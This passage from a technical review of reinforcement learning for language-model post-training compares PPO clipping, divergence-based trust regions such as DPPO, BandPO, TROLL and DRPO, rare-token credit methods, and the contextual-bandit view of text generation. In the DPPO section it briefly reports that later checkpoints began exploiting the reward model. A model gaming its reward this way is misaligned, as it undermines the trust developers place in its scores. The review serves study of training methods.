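*Which Tokens Matter?* (Lv, Zheng et al., 2026) explains the conflict by comparing a token's probability, π, with the entropy at its position, H. Its relative surprisal index is 1 + (log π)/H. A token with a probability of 0.01 scores about 0 when the entropy is 4.6 nats, because it is one of many plausible choices. When the entropy is 0.1 nats, the same token scores about −45, because another token has nearly all the probability. Training only on tokens with moderate scores excludes both predictable tokens and extreme surprises. This improved accuracy on competition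 mathematics by 2 to 3 percentage points over GRPO in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

### Training–inference mismatch

Small differences between the text-generation and training software also matter most for rare tokens. Developers usually generate rollouts with fast programs such as vLLM and compute gradients with slower, more precise ones such as Megatron-LM. Both use the same model parameters but produce slightly different probabilities. Computers round each sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. Some generation programs also store intermediate results at lower precision. The rollouts therefore come from a slightly different policy than the one being trained, even before the first update.

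Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, represent the difference as an error εₖ in each logit, with a maximum size of ε_max. For small errors, the change in a token's log-probability is the gradient vector eₐ − π multiplied by the errors. For a sampled token a with probability p, this gives

(1 − p) εₐ − Σₖ≠ₐ pₖ εₖ

The probabilities of the other tokens add up to 1 − p, so neither part can exceed (1 − p) ε_max in size. The mismatch Δ therefore satisfies

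|Δ| ≤ 2 ε_max (1 − p)

If every logit is accurate to within 0.01, the log-probability of a token with p = 0.99 can be off by at most 0.0002, while that of a token with p = 0.001 can be off by almost 0.02.

This bound explains why high-probability tokens are safe, but it barely changes between uncommon and extremely rare ones, from 0.018 at p = 0.1 to 0.020 at p = 10⁻⁶. Li and colleagues add a second argument, about sampling. If a random error raises a token's probability, the generation software samples that token more often, so sampled tokens tend to be ones whose probability it overestimates.

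For normally distributed errors with variance σ², they calculate that the most likely overestimate of the log-probability is approximately σ²‖gₐ‖², where ‖gₐ‖² is the squared gradient length derived above. In the 99% example, that is 0.0001σ² for the favourite and 1.98σ² for any other token. These overestimates all have the same sign, so they add up over a response. An average overestimate of 0.0001 per token would make a 10,000-token response e ≈ 2.7 times as likely under the generation software as under the training software.

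A trainer could correct for this by weighting each response by the ratio of its two probabilities, but over long responses the ratios vary so much that they add noise. Dynamic vocabulary pruning instead removes the least reliable tokens. At each step, it keeps only tokens whose probability is at least ρ times that of the most likely token, with ρ = e⁻¹³, or about 2.3 in a million. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.6, the cut-off is about 1.4 in a million. The remaining probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. Both programs apply this rule, so the generation software can't sample a removed token and the training software calculates its gradients over the reduced vocabulary.

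Pruning slightly changes the goal of training, because the model maximizes the reward of a restricted policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, Li and colleagues prove that the expected reward changes by at most T(1 − Z), where T is the response length and Z is the smallest share of probability that pruning keeps at any step. If pruning removes at most one millionth of the probability at each of 16,384 steps, the success rate changes by at most 1.6 percentage points. If it removes one ten-thousandth at even one step, the bound exceeds 1 and no longer limits the change. Li and colleagues argue that pruning removes almost no probability in nearly all contexts, but the bound depends on the context where it removes the most. NLPO's mask can discard far more, up to 10% of the probability at every step.

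An experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base tested pruning, using RLOO with 16 responses per mathematics problem and up to 16,384 tokens per response. Each batch was used for only one update, so old data couldn't explain any instability. Plain RLOO collapsed early, as the KL divergence between the generation and training policies rose sharply. Limiting the weight of mismatched tokens left a persistent mismatch and poorer results. With pruning, the divergence stayed stable and the model kept improving.

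Combining pruning with masked importance sampling, another correction for the mismatch, gave the best results. The combination scored 26.55% higher on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, than plain RLOO did at its best, but this figure reflects both changes. All versions, including plain RLOO, also discarded any response containing a token with an extreme mismatch, but this didn't prevent the collapse.

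Pruning is only one way to stabilize training. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025), importance-sampling corrections, clipping and Routing Replay all worked. Routing Replay is a technique for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks. Once training was stable, the same base model reached similar performance with different settings. Clipping has difficulties with rare tokens because it limits the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities.

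### Rare tokens in correct answers

Even with perfectly matched software, a rare token can receive the wrong credit because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If the final answer is correct, GRPO also rewards calculation errors that the model later fixed and stray words that made no difference.

When a rewarded response contains local errors, the erroneous tokens can receive positive credit too. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this positive-credit contamination in *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*. They had Claude Opus 5.5 mark local errors in rewarded responses during the first 50 updates of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Claude found between 1,942 and 3,119 erroneous tokens at each checkpoint, with no sign that training was eliminating them. One correct geometry solution contained corrupted mathematical terms and a string of unrelated Korean text.

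Their method, tail-aware credit calibration (TACO), reduces the reward for tokens that are surprising in their context. Its risk score is

r = −log p − H + log α

where p is the probability of the sampled token, H is the entropy at that position and α is normally 0.01. A positive score means that p is less than α e^(−H). If a token's advantage is positive and its score is above zero, TACO multiplies the advantage by 1 − 0.9(1 − e^(−r)). The multiplier never falls below 0.1, so useful rare tokens can still gain probability if they keep appearing in correct answers.

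A token with a probability of 0.001 keeps about 19% of its positive credit where the model is nearly certain (an entropy of 0.05 nats) and all of it where the entropy is 2.7 nats. Yang and colleagues' reweighting would treat the token the same way at both positions.

Lou and colleagues compared the two methods on eight mathematics and science benchmarks, with three training runs each. The figures are average accuracies in percent:

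| Model | GRPO | Advantage reweighting | TACO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 28.6 | 29.6 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.6 | 41.7 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.1 | 44.3 | 46.3 |

Reweighting improved mathematical reasoning by about a point or less, in line with Yang and colleagues' own results. TACO gained 2 to 3 points over GRPO. When Lou and colleagues doubled the training length for the two smaller models, GRPO's accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off and then fell, while TACO's kept rising.

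Comparisons on the smallest model support the use of context. The full method averaged 31.7%, compared with 29.8% when it ignored entropy and 27.0% when it reduced the credit of randomly chosen tokens. Removing all positive credit from the risky tokens gave 29.1%, so at least some of them were worth learning from. A much broader definition of risk, with α = 0.1, harmed performance early in training. The tests didn't include models larger than 7 billion parameters or tasks such as programming.

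TACO leaves penalties for rare tokens in wrong answers unchanged, and researchers disagree about whether to soften them. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that GRPO gradually eliminates rare uses of words such as "wait" and "however", which can start a new line of reasoning. The researchers protected rare tokens in wrong answers, but only those with more than 2% of the most likely token's probability, and treated anything less likely as noise. On Qwen3-14B-Base, this raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks to 60.17%, an improvement of 2.66% over earlier methods.

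By contrast, *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that restricting the penalties for rare tokens raised entropy and led to collapse. Penalizing a rare token shifts its probability to other tokens, mostly the most likely ones, which helps keep the distribution concentrated. Huang and colleagues' filter may avoid this collapse by leaving the penalties for the least likely tokens in place. Huang and colleagues also found that an ordinary entropy bonus, which makes irrelevant tokens more likely along with useful ones, caused a faster collapse than plain GRPO.

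## Is PPO's clipping still needed, and does it limit the right updates?

Language models can learn without clipping when their responses are short and each batch is used for only one or two updates. When responses run to thousands of tokens, training with no limit on policy change sometimes collapses, even at very small learning rates. Clipping limits this change crudely. It stops updates that raise a rare token's probability after almost no gain, yet lets likely tokens lose a lot of probability.

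### Training without clipping on short responses

In the PPO runs by Ahmadian and colleagues, clipping affected under 5% of the loss, so they tried removing it. When they trained their Llama dialogue model without clipping the policy's or the critic's loss, the reward curve hardly changed. They then removed the probability ratio as well and set λ to 1, which left a plain policy gradient with a learned baseline. If anything, the reward rose slightly.

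Clipping had little opportunity to affect the updates in their experiments. They took two gradient steps per batch, and clipping could take effect only on the second, when the policy had changed by just one step at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The responses were also short, averaging about 17 tokens after PPO and about 60 after RLOO. A penalty for drifting from the reference model further limited how much the policy changed.

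*It's Not You, It's Clipping* (Dwyer, Sobey and Chapman, 2026) provides similar evidence without a reference penalty. Its method, PSPO (probability smoothing policy optimization), drops clipping and replaces the ratio ρ with (1 − α)ρ + α, where α is a constant such as 0.2. The paper describes this as a soft trust region because it pulls the ratio towards 1. But the added α doesn't depend on the policy's parameters, so each token's gradient is the unclipped gradient multiplied by 1 − α, and PSPO never blocks an update, however far the policy has moved. With responses of at most 128 tokens, PSPO still outperformed clipping on a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, solving 79.9% of GSM8K problems.

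Clipping has no effect when there is only one update per batch, but training may still need some other limit. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) reports that training collapsed in this setting as the policy moved far from the reference model. The importance ratio is used both to reweight old data and to decide when to clip, and the study tested these uses separately. Removing the reweighting did no harm as long as clipping remained, but removing the clipping made training unstable in some but not all configurations.

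### Collapse at small learning rates

The 1,460 solvable mathematics problems described earlier test stability, because a stable method should approach 100% accuracy on them. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 64 problems per batch, with a context of up to 8,000 tokens, and took four gradient steps on each batch. They trained in BFloat16, a number format with only two to three significant digits, to expose numerical problems.

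A policy gradient that used the probability ratio but no clipping collapsed, even with a learning rate about as small as Ahmadian and colleagues used. Methods that limited how far the next-token distribution could move from the behaviour policy's stayed stable and earned almost perfect rewards.

To find the harmful updates, Qi and colleagues took the unstable method and blocked as few updates as possible. They dropped a token from the update only if it came from a response with a negative advantage and its probability was at least 0.5 below its value under the behaviour policy. This stabilized training, even though at most 0.5% of updates met both conditions. Raising the threshold to 0.8 only delayed the collapse.

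A token can lose 0.5 of probability only if it started with at least that much, so all the harmful updates penalized tokens that were likely under the behaviour policy. Qi and colleagues suggest that heavily penalizing such tokens damages what the model learned in pretraining. The gradient formula suggests another possible cause. With the probability ratio included, the gradient on a token's own logit is proportional to p(1 − p)/p_old, where p is the token's current probability and p_old is its probability under the behaviour policy. For a token that starts at 0.99, this factor is 0.01 at first and about 0.25 once the probability has dropped to 0.5. If the token is penalized, its probability therefore falls faster as it drops towards 0.5, whereas if it is rewarded, its probability rises more slowly as it approaches 1.

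The experiment is strong evidence for a limit, but it doesn't show that PPO's ratio would miss these cases. A token whose probability has fallen by at least 0.5 has a ratio of at most 0.5, which is below PPO's lower limit of 0.8. So ordinary clipping would also have blocked all of these updates, provided it compared the token with the right policy.

### The policy to measure from

Many open-source programs use the training software to recalculate each token's probability before the first update, and put the result in the denominator of PPO's ratio instead of the probability the token was sampled with. The two values can differ because of the training–inference mismatch.

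Suppose the generation software gave a token a probability of 0.50, the training software calculates 0.35, and the response is wrong. If the denominator is the recalculated 0.35, the ratio starts at 1, and training can lower the probability to 0.28 before clipping takes effect. If the denominator is the behaviour policy's 0.50, the ratio starts at 0.7, so clipping blocks any decrease from the first step.

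In the stress test, a version of PPO that clipped the recalculated ratio collapsed. Qi and colleagues then took one of their stable methods and changed only the policy it measured from, replacing the original probabilities with recalculated ones. The mismatch grew and training collapsed. Their minimal rule for likely tokens also failed when they applied it to recalculated probabilities. Using the original probabilities also saves about a quarter of the training compute, because it skips the recalculation.

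### Why clipping matters in some runs and not in others

Response length is one likely reason for the conflicting results. Qi and colleagues adapted TRPO's guarantee to text, where there is no discounting and the reward usually arrives at the end:

J(π) − J(π_old) ≥ L(π) − 2ξ T(T − 1) D²

Here J is the expected reward, L is the improvement that the surrogate objective predicts, ξ is the largest possible absolute reward, and T is the maximum response length. D is the largest total variation between the two policies in any state. Total variation is the share of probability that has moved from some tokens to others.

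The last term grows roughly with the square of the length. For rewards between 0 and 1, keeping this term below 0.1 requires D below about 0.0045 for responses of 50 tokens and below 0.00003 for responses of 8,000 tokens. A change that is harmless in a short answer can therefore invalidate the surrogate in a long one. In practice, no method stays within these limits, and Qi and colleagues' own method lets a token's probability shift by 0.15 or more. The bound therefore shows why length matters, but it provides no guarantees for real training runs.

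The experiments also differ in the number of gradient steps, the source of the reward and the numerical precision, so we can't separate the effects of these factors. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of six combinations of model and precision. The version with no limit performed strongly in some of them, and adding clipping or a similar hard cut-off sometimes made results worse. But the no-limit version's performance dropped in three of the six, most clearly with Qwen3-4B-Base, whose accuracy on competition problems fell from 25% to 17%. Ahmadian and colleagues' conclusion is therefore sound for the short dialogues and summaries they studied, but a strong starting policy and a small learning rate don't make a limit unnecessary in general.

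### What the probability ratio measures

Qi and colleagues illustrate the weakness of clipping with two tokens:

| Probability before | Probability after | Ratio | Probability moved | Within 0.8 to 1.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | no |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | yes |

PPO would stop the rare token long before it reached 0.01, because clipping acts once its probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.00012, a ratio of 1.2. The likely token can fall from 0.99 to 0.792 before clipping acts, a change almost 10,000 times as large. Clipping never limits increases for tokens that start with a probability above about 0.83, because their ratio can't reach 1.2.

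The theory behind trust regions limits the change in the whole distribution, which total variation measures. For one state,

TV = ½ Σₐ |π(a) − π_old(a)|

Multiplying and dividing each term by π_old(a) gives

TV = ½ Σₐ π_old(a) |π(a)/π_old(a) − 1| = ½ E|ρ − 1|

where the average is over tokens sampled from the behaviour policy. As *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) notes, |ρ − 1|/2 is therefore an estimate of total variation from a single sample. It is correct on average but can be far off for any particular token.

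Suppose a policy has only two tokens, and their probabilities change from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.98 and 0.02. The total variation distance between the old and new policies is 0.01. The estimate from a single sampled token is about 0.005 (half the true value) if the model sampled the likely token, and 0.5 (50 times the true value) if it sampled the rare one. PPO would block further increases in the rare token's probability but allow further decreases in the likely token's, although the distribution has changed by the same amount in both cases.

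The problem arises when the probabilities are very unequal. Qi and colleagues attribute it to the large vocabularies of language models, but this example needs only two actions, so a very confident Atari agent would have the same problem. A language model makes such choices thousands of times per response, so it samples many unlikely tokens. Yao and colleagues found that 7.8% of the tokens sampled from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base had a probability of 0.01 or less. Since the training–inference mismatch is largest for these tokens, rounding errors can also trigger clipping.

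### Limiting the probability moved

Qi and colleagues' alternative is DPPO (divergence proximal policy optimization), which keeps PPO's structure but replaces the test for when to stop. Its objective is

L_DPPO = E[ Σₜ Mₜ ρₜ Âₜ ]

The mask Mₜ is 0, which removes the token's gradient, when both of these conditions hold:

- The next-token distribution has moved too far from the behaviour policy: D > d, where D is the total variation or the KL divergence and d is a fixed limit.
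- The update would move the token's probability further away: Âₜ > 0 and ρₜ > 1, or Âₜ < 0 and ρₜ < 1.

Otherwise Mₜ is 1. Like PPO, DPPO never blocks an update that brings a token back towards its old probability.

Calculating D exactly would require storing the whole distribution at every position, which for Qwen3 means 151,936 numbers per token. DPPO's binary approximation divides the vocabulary into the sampled token and everything else. The total variation then reduces to

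D = |π(aₜ | sₜ) − π_old(aₜ | sₜ)|

and needs only the two probabilities that PPO already uses. The approximation can underestimate the change. If the sampled token stays at 0.2 while two other tokens exchange 0.4 of probability, the binary value is 0 and the true value is 0.4. A more detailed version tracks the 20 most likely tokens separately. It performed about as well as the binary one, so such hidden shifts probably caused little trouble in these experiments.

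Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) derived almost the same rule differently in *BandPO*. They calculated how high or low a single token's ratio can go while the whole distribution stays within a given divergence d. For total variation, the limits are 1 ± d/p_old, so the clipping range is wider for rarer tokens. This is equivalent to DPPO's binary rule because |ρ − 1| × p_old is the change in the token's probability.

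The table below gives the value at which each rule would stop a token's probability from moving further. The KL column uses a limit of 0.05, as in both the DPPO and BandPO experiments.

| Starting probability and direction | Ratio 0.8 to 1.2 | Total variation 0.15 | KL divergence 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001, rising | 0.00012 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.1, rising | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 0.1, falling | 0.08 | no limit | 0.03 |
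| 0.5, rising | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.5, falling | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.99, falling | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

PPO's clipping and a total-variation limit roughly agree for a token with a probability of 0.5, but they differ for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1, where the exact limit matters. Qi and colleagues set the total-variation limit to 0.2 in most of their larger experiments, which would allow the fall from 0.99 to 0.80 that they use to criticize PPO. Total variation also doesn't stop rare tokens from disappearing, because a token with a probability of 0.1 can fall to almost zero without reaching a limit of 0.15.

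### Freeing rare tokens from clipping

Clipping mostly blocks updates to low-probability tokens. When Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO, the clipped tokens typically had probabilities below 0.15 and often appeared at high-entropy positions. The researchers then removed the clipping limits only for tokens below a chosen probability. With a threshold of 0.1, training was substantially faster.

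The effect also depended on which limit was removed. Removing only the upper limit, which lets the probabilities of rare tokens in good responses rise freely, kept entropy high but did not significantly speed up training. Removing only the lower limit, which lets the probabilities of rare tokens in bad responses fall freely, sped up early learning, but performance later dropped as the policy lost entropy. Removing both limits worked best, which is surprising because most proposals for helping rare tokens loosen only the upper limit.

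In a separate run with Qwen3-4B-Base, the most frequently clipped tokens included digits, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since". Qi and colleagues conclude that clipping interferes with tokens essential to reasoning. These lists of clipped tokens are weaker evidence than the experiments, because they rank tokens by how often clipping blocked them, and common words such as "the" also appear near the top.

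In five larger experiments on mathematics, with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO also learned faster than GRPO and reached higher final accuracy. It helped in preference fine-tuning too, where Ahmadian and colleagues had found clipping harmless. After 150 steps of training against a reward model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had a reward of 51.3 with DPPO and 36.7 with GRPO. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, was 80.9% with DPPO and 77.1% with GRPO. Later checkpoints had higher rewards but lower benchmark scores, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit the reward model.

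### Other ways to limit an update

DAPO, a widely used training recipe from 2025, makes the smallest change to PPO. It raises the upper clipping limit, usually from 1.2 to 1.28, and leaves the lower one at 0.8. A token with probability 0.0001 can then rise to 0.000128 instead of 0.00012, so rare tokens can gain barely more probability per batch than before. Raising the limit far enough to matter for rare tokens would remove it for common ones. For example, letting a token rise from 0.08 to 0.48 would require a limit of 6, which a token at 0.8 can never reach because its probability can't exceed 1.

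Li and colleagues compared this recipe with BandPO. The figures are average accuracies in percent on three mathematics competitions:

| Model | Ratio 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio 0.8 to 1.28 | BandPO | BandPO, looser for likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 39.5 | 40.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 17.6 | 20.5 | 22.0 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.0 | 48.4 | 51.4 | 50.6 |
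| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 47.2 |

The last column shows a variant that keeps BandPO's wide limits for rare tokens but lets the probabilities of likely tokens rise as far as DAPO does. Its accuracy was 0.2 to 1.5 points lower than BandPO's on all four models. Part of BandPO's benefit therefore seems to come from its tighter limits on likely tokens.

BandPO blocked about as many tokens overall as ordinary clipping did. On the 3-billion-parameter model, tokens with probabilities below 0.2 that were becoming more likely made up about 20% of the tokens clipped under fixed limits, and up to 60% in the first 50 steps of ordinary clipping. Under BandPO, their share was close to zero.

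CISPO, introduced with the MiniMax-M1 model, addresses the same complaint by keeping every token's gradient and capping only the ratio that multiplies it. With a cap of 3, a token whose ratio has reached 100 is weighted as if its ratio were 3, but training can keep raising its probability. CISPO therefore limits each token's weight in an update but not how far the policy can move. In Qi and colleagues' stress test, training with CISPO collapsed even sooner than training without the cap. They suspect that the cap mostly reduces the weight of rare tokens and so biases the gradient. Training with CISPO also collapsed in one of their larger experiments, although it was steadier in others.

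GSPO (group sequence policy optimization) uses one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of its token ratios. In a response of 1,000 tokens, a single token with a ratio of 100 raises this mean only from 1 to 1.0046. The clipping range therefore has to be much narrower than PPO's, and a response that crosses the limit loses the gradients of all its tokens. Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025) found in *TROLL* that GSPO with clipping diverged on Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. GSPO trained normally on both models when they replaced clipping with their own limit.

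TROLL (trust region optimization for large language models) limits how far the distribution at each position can move from the old one. When the KL divergence between the two is too large, TROLL replaces the new distribution with a mixture, made by averaging their log-probabilities with a weight chosen to meet the limit and then rescaling. The policy gradient uses this mixture, which still depends on the network's output, so tokens beyond the limit continue to provide a learning signal that clipping would remove. An extra loss term pulls the network's output towards the mixture. To save memory, TROLL stores only the most likely tokens, and 5 to 10 of them usually hold 99.999% of the probability.

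With GRPO on Qwen3-8B, TROLL raised accuracy from 64.0% to 69.1% on held-out problems from the training collection. With PPO, including its critic, accuracy rose from 60.2% to 71.5%. Gains varied more on other mathematics benchmarks, where GRPO improved by only one point, PPO improved by about eight, and a GRPO variant called Dr. GRPO got slightly worse. TROLL adjusted roughly as many tokens as clipping blocked, so, as with BandPO, the improvement can't be explained by restraining more tokens. The tests covered models of up to 14 billion parameters and no mixture-of-experts models.

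DPPO silences tokens beyond its limit just as PPO does, which is the main complaint in Yao and colleagues' paper from June 2026. Four of its six authors had also worked on DPPO. Once a token has moved too far, the mask stops its gradient but does nothing to bring it back, and a tiny change near the limit can switch the gradient fully on or off. Their method, DRPO (divergence regularized policy optimization), multiplies each gradient by a weight instead. When an update would move a token further away, the weight is

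w = 1 − |π(aₜ | sₜ) − π_old(aₜ | sₜ)| / d

The weight shrinks to zero at the limit and becomes negative beyond it. With d = 0.15, a penalized token whose probability has fallen from 0.99 to 0.80 gets a weight of −0.27, so the update raises the probability again. When an update already moves the token towards its old probability, the minus sign in the weight's formula becomes a plus, which makes the update stronger.

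DRPO matched or beat the best competing method in all six settings, while DPPO often learned more slowly. A variant that used these weights only beyond DPPO's limit did about as well, which suggests that the corrective push matters more than the gradual slowdown before the limit. However, the paper gives DRPO's limit as 12.5, and two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so it is unclear how strong the correction was in these runs.

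Other critics question different parts of DPPO. According to *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL*, DPPO improved only the test of distance and still judges an update's direction from the sampled token alone. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects to using the same limit at every position. *EPIC* (2026) sets limits that vary by position and measures the change over all the text written so far.

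### How rare tokens can be both too strong and too restricted

Yang and colleagues improved training by reducing the influence of rare tokens, whose gradients dominate an update, while Qi and colleagues improved it by exempting rare tokens from clipping. Rare tokens dominate updates and are clipped often for the same reason. The length of a token's gradient at the logits and the speed at which its ratio moves are both roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. The tokens that most affect the network's shared parameters are therefore also the first to be clipped. For example, if an update raises one token's logit by 0.25, the ratio becomes 1.28 for a token with probability 0.0001 and 1.002 for a token with probability 0.99.

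Clipping is still a poor way to reduce the dominance of rare tokens. At the first step of each batch, a rare token's full gradient still affects the shared parameters, and it drops to zero after a small change in the token's probability. Yang and colleagues instead reweight advantages, which reduces the influence of rare tokens from the first step but never removes it completely. They added this reweighting to GRPO and kept its clipping, so their results don't show that clipping rare tokens is beneficial.

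The experiments also affected somewhat different tokens. Qi and colleagues freed every token with probability below 0.1 from clipping, including many at high-entropy positions, whereas Lou and colleagues' TACO reduces credit only for tokens that are surprising for their position. A trainer could do both by limiting how much probability each token gains or loses and giving less credit to tokens that are implausible in context.

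## What changes when the next state is fully determined by the chosen token?

In plain text generation the environment adds no randomness, so a trainer can treat a whole response as a single action without ruling out any policy. Training can still be hard, because the model's own choices can make rewards noisy or extremely rare. The main practical benefit is that training can restart from any point in a response.

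### Where the noise in the return comes from

When a language model adds the token "is" to "The color of the sky", the next state is always "The color of the sky is". By contrast, when a robot repeats the same command to push a box, friction and small motor errors can send the box to different places. The sky example comes from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025), which lists the transitions as known for language models and board games, and as unknown for robot locomotion and Atari.

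For a fixed starting state, with no discounting and with reward noise that is independent of the transitions, the variance of the return G has three parts:

Var(G) = Σₜ E[Var(Q(sₜ, aₜ) | sₜ)] + Σₜ E[Var(V(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ, aₜ)] + Σₜ E[Var(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ)]

The first sum comes from the policy's sampling, the second from the environment and the third from the reward. In text generation, sₜ and aₜ determine sₜ₊₁, so the second sum is zero.

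Suppose a robot chooses between a soft and a hard push with equal probability. The soft push moves a box onto the target 80% of the time and the hard push 40% of the time, and success earns a reward of 1. The variance of the return is 0.24, of which 0.04 comes from the robot's choice and 0.20 from the environment. Now suppose a language model chooses between two opening tokens with equal probability, and answers correctly 80% of the time after one and 40% after the other, for the same reward. The variance is again 0.24, but all of it comes from the policy, with 0.04 from the first token and 0.20 from the later ones.

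Deterministic transitions don't guarantee low variance. Ahmadian and colleagues' argument against accepting bias to reduce variance also depends on the policy giving consistently good or consistently bad answers to the same prompt. If a model solves a problem half the time, a reward of 0 or 1 has its largest possible variance.

The reward can add noise too. If a grader gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, the total variance in the text example stays close to 0.24, but 0.09 of it now comes from the grader. A trained reward model normally gives the same response the same score, so its mistakes are systematic and more samples don't average them out. Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise to the reward model's scores to imitate inconsistent human judgement. At the higher noise levels, RLOO lost much less reward than RAFT. RAFT trains only on the best-scoring response to each prompt, so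 it does worse when noise changes the ranking.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) describes this setting as a "deterministic contextual MDP", in which the prompt is random and everything after it follows from the policy's choices. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard formal model of states, actions and rewards.) The prompts in a batch also differ in difficulty, and a separate baseline for each prompt removes these differences from the gradient estimate.

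### Treating a response as one action

In a contextual bandit problem, the agent sees a context, chooses one action and receives a reward. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that deterministic transitions reduce text generation to this problem, with the prompt as the context and the complete response as the action. Some critics use the same reduction to argue that the training is a form of supervised learning.

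In *One Framework to Rule Them All*, Cai (2025) traces the idea to machine translation work that predates chatbots. Researchers trained translation systems on users' ratings of whole sentences and called the problem bandit structured prediction.

The reduction works because a policy that chooses whole responses and one that chooses token by token are interchangeable. Suppose a whole-response policy continues "The color of the sky" with "is blue" 60% of the time, "is grey" 20% and "was red" 20%. A token-by-token policy produces the same responses with the same probabilities if it chooses "is" with probability 0.8 and then "blue" with probability 0.75. In general, the probability of the next token is the total probability of all responses that begin with the extended prefix, divided by the total probability of all responses that begin with the current prefix. Every distribution over responses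 therefore has a token-by-token version with the same expected reward, so choosing the whole response at once does not lower the best achievable expected reward.

A robot can do much worse if it commits to its actions in advance instead of observing the result of each one. Suppose the first push sends a box left or right with equal probability, and the second push succeeds only from the matching side. A robot that looks before its second push always succeeds, but one that commits to both pushes in advance succeeds half the time. The only new input a language model gets between tokens is its own output, unless a tool or a user adds text partway through.

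The reduction also explains why language models usually train with a discount factor of 1. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the problem is a contextual bandit when there is no discounting and no further actions follow the response. If the only reward is the final score, every token then has the same return. With the factor of 0.99 that PPO used for robots, a reward at the end of a 1,000-token response would count for about 0.004% of its value at the first token. Responses end, so they don't need discounting to keep returns finite, as tasks that never end do. Sun and van der Schaar point out that discounting also favors shorter responses, whereas with a factor of 1 a correct answer is worth the same after 300 tokens or 300,000.

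Ahmadian and colleagues tested the bandit view by comparing REINFORCE, which treated the whole response as one action, with a policy gradient that treated each token as an action. GPT-4 judged the results against reference answers. The figures are win rates in percent:

| Task and model | Whole response | Token by token |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.7 | 70.4 |
| Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | 37.9 | 36.4 |
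| Dialogue, Llama 7B | 55.3 | 52.3 |

REINFORCE, which takes the simpler view, did at least as well on all three. But it used a running average of past rewards as its baseline, while the token-level method used a learned estimate for each prefix, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the choice of action from that of baseline quality. The Llama models' responses were also short, averaging 47 and 39 tokens.

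### One gradient, two views

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. Multiplying the gradient by the response's reward R gives

R ∇ log π(y | x) = Σₜ R ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where x is the prompt and y is the complete response. The left side is the REINFORCE gradient for one large action, and the right side is the sum of the gradients for its tokens. This identity holds for robots as well, because the environment's probabilities drop out of the policy gradient.

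The equality holds even if individual tokens should have their own rewards. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) considers unknown token rewards that add up to the response's score. A token's return should include only rewards from that token onwards, whereas the score also includes earlier ones. But the earlier rewards depend only on the prefix, so they act as a baseline and their effect on the gradient averages to zero. The score alone therefore gives the correct gradient on average, although a reliable estimate may take many more samples.

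The two views lead to different algorithms only through the parts that developers add to this gradient:

| Part | Each token is an action | The response is one action |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | can differ for every prefix | one per prompt |
| Probability ratio | one per token | product of all token ratios |
| Clipping | can remove single tokens | removes the whole response |
| Penalty for leaving the reference model | a token's return includes its own and later penalties | every token's return includes all penalties |

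Cai writes RLOO, GRPO and ReMax as the same sum over tokens with different baselines. ReMax's baseline is the reward of the response the model gives when it always picks the most likely token.

The ratios can differ greatly in long responses. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* writes each token's ratio as 1 + δₜ, so the ratio for the response is

Πₜ (1 + δₜ) ≈ 1 + Σₜ δₜ

The approximation leaves out products such as δ₁δ₂. If these products are ignored, the token-level objective has the same gradient as the response-level one. For 1,000 tokens that each have a ratio of 1.0001, the exact product is 1.105 and the approximation is 1.1. With ratios of 1.002, the exact product is 7.4 and the approximation is only 3, even though every ratio is well within PPO's clipping range.

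Most algorithms mix the token-level and whole-response views. GRPO gives all tokens in a response the same advantage but clips them one by one. Lambert notes that many GRPO implementations add the reference penalty to the loss separately for each token, while many PPO and RLOO implementations subtract it from the reward before they calculate advantages. *CPGD* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) derives its algorithm for whole responses and then applies the clipping token by token.

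### Predictable but still hard

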